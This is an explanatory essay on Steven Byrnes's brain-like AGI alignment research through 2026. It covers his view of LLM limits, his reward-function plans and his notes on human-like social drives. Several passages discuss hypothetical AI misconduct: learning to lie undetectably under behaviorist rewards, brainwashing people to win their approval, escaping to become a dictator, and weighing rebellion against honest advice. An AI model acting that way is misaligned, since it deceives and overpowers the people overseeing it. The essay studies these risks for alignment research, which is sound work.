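The main item on Byrnes's list is building new knowledge on top of new knowledge. Most of an LLM's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers its developers set by training. Anything it works out afterwards has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Humanity started with no textbooks and over thousands of years invented language, science and the world economy. Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs would manage anything similar if they were sealed in a box for as long with only a virtual world to play in. He thinks an LLM might come up with a new mathematical concept, but he doesn't think it could absorb the concept, play with it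 for months and then build on it.

Liron suggested fixing this by having another process watch the AI, take notes and retrain it every few days. Byrnes said later in the interview that this kind of open-ended learning would require a different paradigm, and that an LLM altered to do it would become more ruthless and alien. The claim about a different paradigm makes his forecast fairly hard to disprove, because if someone did get an LLM to learn continually, he could call the result the new paradigm he had been expecting. But he also warned readers in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) not to conclude that LLMs can't possibly scale to superintelligence.

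A reader of the June note objected that nobody expects LLMs in their original form to become AGI, because the obvious path is to train them further by reinforcement learning on a great variety of tasks. Byrnes answered that by 2026 this training was part of what "LLM" meant, and that he still disagreed. A month later, Byrnes (2026) argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that LLMs owe far more to their first stage of training, in which they learn to predict human text, than to reinforcement learning. He estimated that even if reinforcement learning took half the computing, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also noted that people can still mostly follow the reasoning LLMs write down, which he wouldn't expect if reinforcement learning had transformed them.

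Several commenters replied that a little information can matter enormously if it governs how a model reasons or what it pursues. One of Byrnes's own examples supports them. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and before reinforcement learning a model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, that chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Byrnes's point was that the model has found no new path to the solution. But it can now often solve a problem it almost never solved before, so knowing where an LLM's abilities came from doesn't settle how far they can go.

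### The evidence of 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with his views. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) listed OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and ten newer results from the company's latest model. It also listed two results Anthropic had obtained with AI in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. Byrnes had said in July that mathematicians could understand the unit distance result quickly, using concepts they already had.

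In the interview with Liron, Byrnes said that LLMs struggle more the further they go into territory no human has explored. That claim is now hard to defend for mathematics. Finding a mathematical counterexample is a weaker test of his claim about accumulating knowledge, since it may need only concepts that mathematicians already have. A better test would be an AI that started a new branch of mathematics and worked in it for a year, learning as it went.

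Byrnes also thinks LLMs are, and always will be, worse than humans at the research needed to invent a new AI paradigm. He expects LLMs to help in roughly the way the programming library PyTorch or the code-sharing site GitHub does.

One commenter on the June note basically agreed with that description of the LLMs of 2026, but saw a fairly smooth path from them to dangerous AGI, which AI companies might plausibly follow over several years. So the two disagree mainly about whether the description will "always" hold, which no test of today's models could settle.

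Byrnes thinks it matters little to his alignment work whether humans or LLMs invent the next paradigm, because the resulting AI would pose much the same problem. But it could greatly affect how much time he has. In 2024 a reader suggested that scaled-up LLMs might be clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, yet just good enough to develop a better design within a year or two. Byrnes would then run out of time even though he had been right about the algorithm. His rough guess in June 2026 was 5 to 25 years, though he said it could be more or less.

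The blogger Scott Alexander argued in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that even people who are sure LLMs can't become AGI should not expect a long wait. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The chance of waiting more than another *r* years is usually given as *t*/(*t* + *r*). Transformers were nine years old, so the median wait for an equally big advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which was 16 years old, there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five years. The method is crude, because each estimate uses only one past interval and assumes that a single advance will be enough.

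Byrnes had reached a similar conclusion without the formula. He wrote in 2023 that 10 or 20 years was more than enough time to invent and scale up a new technique. Two years later, he told someone who put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1% that this was far too confident, even if LLMs never became AGI. He added that the next paradigm might already be ten years old but not yet impressive enough for anyone to have heard of it. Alexander expects the big AI companies to leave such ideas alone as long as scaling LLMs keeps working, but George's group at Astera can work on them now.

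## From neuroscience to an alignment plan: the 2025 agenda and its results

In the second part of *My AGI safety research*, his 2024 review, Byrnes put the social instincts project on hold. He had a rough theory of how the instincts work and wanted to use it to work out what reward function and training environment a brain-like AGI should have, how developers should test it, and what they should do with it once they had it. He expected to return to neuroscience later, once he had thought hard about what AGI safety needed from it. Meanwhile he would follow the wider field, continue his teaching and outreach, and probably turn some of his blog posts into a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal in the spring.

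He did switch to alignment, and found it slow going. In the December 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that his 2024 research had felt like zipping down a street and his 2025 research like wading through waist-deep mud. One reason is that questions about the brain certainly have answers, while questions about alignment may not. He also thought he understood most of the topics surrounding a neuroscience puzzle, which was much less true in alignment. To keep his spirits up, he listed what he had learned since 2024. The list got long, and he described himself as ending the year in "a noticeably different part of the mud".

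He mostly didn't return to neuroscience. His posts on sympathy and approval were part of an attempt to predict how an AGI with such instincts would behave. Apart from those, he published three hypotheses about what triggers sexual attraction and spent a day or two responding to a psychology blog and a week on heritability. As the break continued, he posted excerpts from his neuroscience to-do list in case readers wanted to take over any of the items. He continued his outreach with two podcast interviews, a new version of his standard talk, two conferences and a workshop.

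Byrnes doesn't mention the planned journal paper in his 2025 review. In May 2026 he posted the third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* as a 26-page preprint on Zenodo, an open repository, and the Zenodo record doesn't list a journal. One reader of the 2024 review had welcomed the idea of a paper and suggested leaving out the "friendly AI" motivation, and the preprint's abstract doesn't mention AI.

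### Why he expects alignment to be hard

The question of what developers should do with an AGI led Byrnes to his disagreements with other researchers. Some of them give humanity at least a 50% chance of surviving superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but he is more pessimistic. In the first of his two "Foom & Doom" posts, he explained why he expects brain-like AGI to become superintelligent very fast, and a single system to end up dominant. In the second, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explained why today's helpful and cooperative LLMs don't reassure him. He thinks alignment is much harder than most people working on LLMs believe, though not quite as intractable as it seems to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI.

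He meant to write a third post, about a world with several rival AGIs, but he remained confused and gave up. By then he was more confident that one system would dominate, which would make the question moot, though it would still matter if he is wrong about the speed.

Byrnes credits most of the good behavior of LLMs to their first stage of training, on human text. One commenter objected that this stage only gives a model a range of potential behaviors, and that reinforcement learning then does most of the alignment by selecting among them. If so, reinforcement learning would look less dangerous, at least when it starts from a model trained on human text. The commenter thought the brain also combines reinforcement learning with a lot of predictive learning. Byrnes agrees that the brain learns by prediction, but says rewards determine what it does with its predictions.

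### Two plans

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two general ideas of what a solution might look like. Plan 1 is to shape the AGI's desires directly, so that it wants to obey its developers, follow the law or invent a better solar cell. In a 2023 post, he described a version of this as a plan for only "mediocre alignment". Plan 2 is to shape the desires indirectly, by giving the AGI a reward function copied from or inspired by human social instincts.

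Plan 2 is attractive because at least a few people turn out wise and kind. Byrnes argues that if humans can reach a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if humans can't, we are "screwed no matter what". Much depends on how human-like the AGIs would have to be, since nobody has seen how a human mind behaves when it is far more powerful than everyone around it.

At the end of 2025, Byrnes thought both plans had severe problems that might not be solvable, and that each felt like "a hacky mess". He also found Plan 1 unnerving because it would produce a motivation system unlike that of any creature that has ever lived. But his main worry about Plan 1 was that the AGI would keep learning. If developers gave it a desire to follow the law, it would go on to invent technologies that no legislature imagined and understand the old concepts in new ways, and the developers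 would have to hope that it still wanted what they meant.

The developers could keep correcting it, but that has its own danger. Byrnes described this choice in a 2025 post on "under-sculpting" and "over-sculpting" an AGI's desires, and again in July 2026 in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. For example, human reviewers might label an AGI's statements honest or dishonest, and the labels would train its gut reactions. Over-sculpting happens if the training never stops, because the AGI will eventually tell lies that the reviewers can't recognize, and it will learn from their labels that such lies are good. Under-sculpting is the danger if the training stops while the reviewers can still keep up. The AGI will keep an aversion to lying as it understood lying at the time, but it may later discover ways to mislead people that this aversion doesn't cover.

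The two plans were points on this spectrum, but knowing that "didn't really help". Byrnes kept ruling out one approach because of the first danger and then another because of the second, and he began to suspect that no solution existed. In July 2026 he decided this reasoning was a mistake, because human societies face the same choice whenever they have to apply their values to a changed world, and would even if AGI were impossible. If forced to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue, as people do.

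He also corrected his earlier belief that pauses in learning, such as those in his theory of social instincts, have something to do with why people aren't ruthless. He now thinks that such pauses produce things like phobias and risk aversion, and that niceness depends on what the reward function responds to.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

In the 2025 work he was proudest of, Byrnes argued that what he calls "behaviorist" reward functions lead to scheming. These reward an AI based only on its visible actions and their results, not on its thoughts. If developers punish every lie they catch, the AI may learn either not to lie or not to get caught. Both lessons earn the same score until the AI thinks of a lie that nobody could detect, and from then on the second earns more.

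In Byrnes's theory, human social instincts aren't behaviorist, because Approval Reward can respond to thoughts alone. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he called on other researchers to explore such possibilities, because he thinks people are "thinking too narrowly about what reward functions can even look like".

Developers would have to build the equivalent for an AGI, and the July 2026 notes list three ingredients. First, the AGI's concepts of human emotions need labels that the reward function can read. Byrnes leans toward letting the AGI watch many videos of people and then searching its learned model for those concepts. Second, the AGI must use the concepts when it notices somebody, which would take detectors for faces and voices like those in the brainstem. Third, it needs experience with people, including live conversations in which someone is pleased or displeased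 with it. Developers could choose whose approval the AGI wants by programming a classifier to recognize those people, an advantage over parents, who "watch helplessly" as teenagers choose whom to admire. Byrnes admits that the first ingredient runs into the sculpting problem, since developers must decide whether to keep updating the labels.

Byrnes would leave spite out of an AGI, most simply by fixing the friend/enemy setting of the compassion / spite circuit at "friend". He thinks sympathy for victims and ordinary planning would be enough for such an AGI to stand up to bullies. But the circuit depends on simulating other people's feelings, and an AGI that had never felt spite might simulate spiteful people badly. It might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

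### Kindness without equals

By December 2025, Byrnes's biggest concern about Plan 2 was probably a version of a question a reader had raised in 2022, whether an ordinary person would use superhuman powers well. He worried that human social instincts might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where others have enough power to push back. Those conditions might have to last as long as the agent runs, and he doubted that developers could provide anything like them for an AGI.

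Byrnes spent much of early 2026 arguing with himself about this, and published the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he stays honest by imagining getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that it couldn't imagine being caught in, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. If it craved admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

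The optimist replies that fear of getting caught doesn't explain Byrnes's behavior very well. Byrnes worries about being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, but he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. He cares about being honest and correct, and takes pride in it. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character.

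Byrnes concluded that virtues of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in "a certain kind of setup". His evidence is thin, since it is largely his own introspection and he has never had such power. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades, as a ruler whom power didn't ruin, but concedes that Lee's power wasn't absolute. He only partly answers the pessimist's point that people stop behaving decently without social contact, or with unchecked power over others. He hopes that developers could find and adjust whatever makes people need contact with others to stay decent.

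The other objection from 2022, that human compassion fades for creatures unlike us, also remains in the notes, along with the opposite worry, that compassion can extend to teddy bears. Byrnes would tune an AGI's detectors to people and leave out animals. He expects the AGI to treat animals as well as people want it to. He also recognizes that detectors only start the process. An AGI with Sympathy Reward would share the human motive to dehumanize those who suffer.

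Even perfectly aimed sympathy would be dangerous on its own. An AGI that simply wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward prevents this in humans by making people proud to follow norms and respect what others want. The pessimist fears that the AGI would instead slowly nudge human norms toward endless bliss. The optimist answers that an AGI with foresight would notice the drift and object to it. The optimist also argues that very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some setting in between should work. This argument shows at most that sympathy can matter without dominating, not that an AGI with such a setting would be safe or would keep that balance as it learned. Byrnes grants that nobody knows the right setting.

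### A truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd

In the notes, Byrnes assumes that a research group already has a ruthless brain-like AGI and that its programmers ask him what reward function to use. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. Using the AGI to cure cancer wouldn't help much, because somebody else would soon build a superintelligence that escaped control. So Byrnes wants motives for the AGI that developers know how to install, that would help protect the world from such a superintelligence within months, and that people would agree to.

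His favorite candidate is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website, work out what to do about superintelligence, and tell people what it found whether or not they liked it. He describes this as his own job, done better and perhaps 100 times faster. He has often criticized plans to have AI solve alignment, but he says this one differs because humans would have to solve most of the alignment problem before building the AGI, and the AGI would mainly think about how to defend the world.

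To work out how an AGI might come to take pride in honesty, Byrnes compares two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may admire people who love wine and want to impress them. Or he may love wine himself, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes distrusts the first path for an AGI because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest and earns the same approval. He prefers the second, in which an AGI that innately hated confusion and loved understanding might come to take pride in clarity and in sharing what it had worked out. He explains his own honesty this way, and suspects that this familiarity is part of why he likes the idea. He also admits that the path depends on some "cross-talk" between thoughts that he can't yet explain, and that anyone who knew algorithms but had never met a human would find the scheme crazy.

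He likes the alternatives less. An AGI that wanted to be helpful would flatter people if it sought their immediate approval, and brainwash them if it sought their eventual approval. An AGI that acted on its own conclusions could probably stop rogue superintelligences, but he expects it would escape and become a global dictator, though he hopes a benevolent one. He also considered asking an AGI to work out how to copy human minds into computers. Without existing brain scans, it might first have to invent injectable nanobots to record trillions of synapses.

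Byrnes says of his favorite plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail". One likely failure is that the AGI would recommend something drastic and nobody would believe it. The AGI might earn trust by being right about mathematics or forecasting, or it might be extremely persuasive, but a persuasive AGI with a mistaken idea would be dangerous.

Some of the people Byrnes would most need to convince are his colleagues at Astera. In a footnote, he says that those building brain-like AGI there are "very much not all on the same page" as he is about extinction, and he points to his reply to George, now Astera's head of AI. He lists Astera, along with OpenAI, among the groups that set out to build AGI more safely than others would. As far as he can tell, the spread of such projects has only made things worse.

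A reader of the notes proposed a different motive, extreme aversion to risk. A risk-averse AI might prefer a small, certain payment for honest work to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes answered with a toy example in which a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and honest advice has a probability *p* of being accepted and preventing catastrophe. If the AI values catastrophe at 0, the payment plus a safe world at *G*, and ruling the universe at *I*, it will prefer honesty only when

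*p* × *G* > 0.5 × *I*, or *p* > 0.5 × *I*/*G*.

Risk aversion can bring *I* down close to *G*, but ruling the universe is still worth at least as much to the AI as the payment, so *p* must exceed 50% however cautious the AI is. Byrnes thinks protecting the world is too hard to count on that. Flattering advice may also beat honest advice, since it earns the payment for certain. The reader agreed that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but argued that *p* could approach 100% if people let the AI carry out its plans itself. Byrnes replied that "the prison doors are open" for such an AI, so it wouldn't need to rebel.

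His own plan would also fail if *p* were low. An AGI that valued honesty for its own sake might give good advice even if people were unlikely to take it, but the plan would work only if they took it.

### After the notes

At the end of 2025, Byrnes planned to spend 2026 solving the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, proving it unsolvable, or at least making progress toward one or the other. He wanted pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and ways to test parts of the plan in advance. The first steps were to work out what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do, and how its desires would hold up as it learned. The July notes, which took about four months, address both questions but contain no finished reward function or test protocols. Byrnes calls them "very very far short" of a fleshed-out plan. He had become much more pessimistic about Plan 1, so he now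 places most of his hope in Plan 2.

Byrnes's next project would take him partway back to the neuroscience he had put on hold. He thinks genes that set the strength of people's innate drives explain much of why some people are honest even when it hurts them, while others say whatever pleases. He wants to compare his theory with the large literature on personality to learn which drive strengths produce an adult who cares about the truth. One commenter warned that he might find little to work with, because research linking personality to genes and the brain is sparse and scattered. In 2024 he had said he would return to neuroscience once he knew what he wanted from it, and his question is now much more specific than it was then.

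On 4 December 2026 he posted the fourth of his reviews, again titled *My AGI safety research*. He copied his account of the danger from the previous year's review, with minor updates. Above that account he put a joke adapted from the television comedy *The Good Place*, in which a character hears that mythical animals are available and hopes to get an intervention that reliably makes AI less dangerous.
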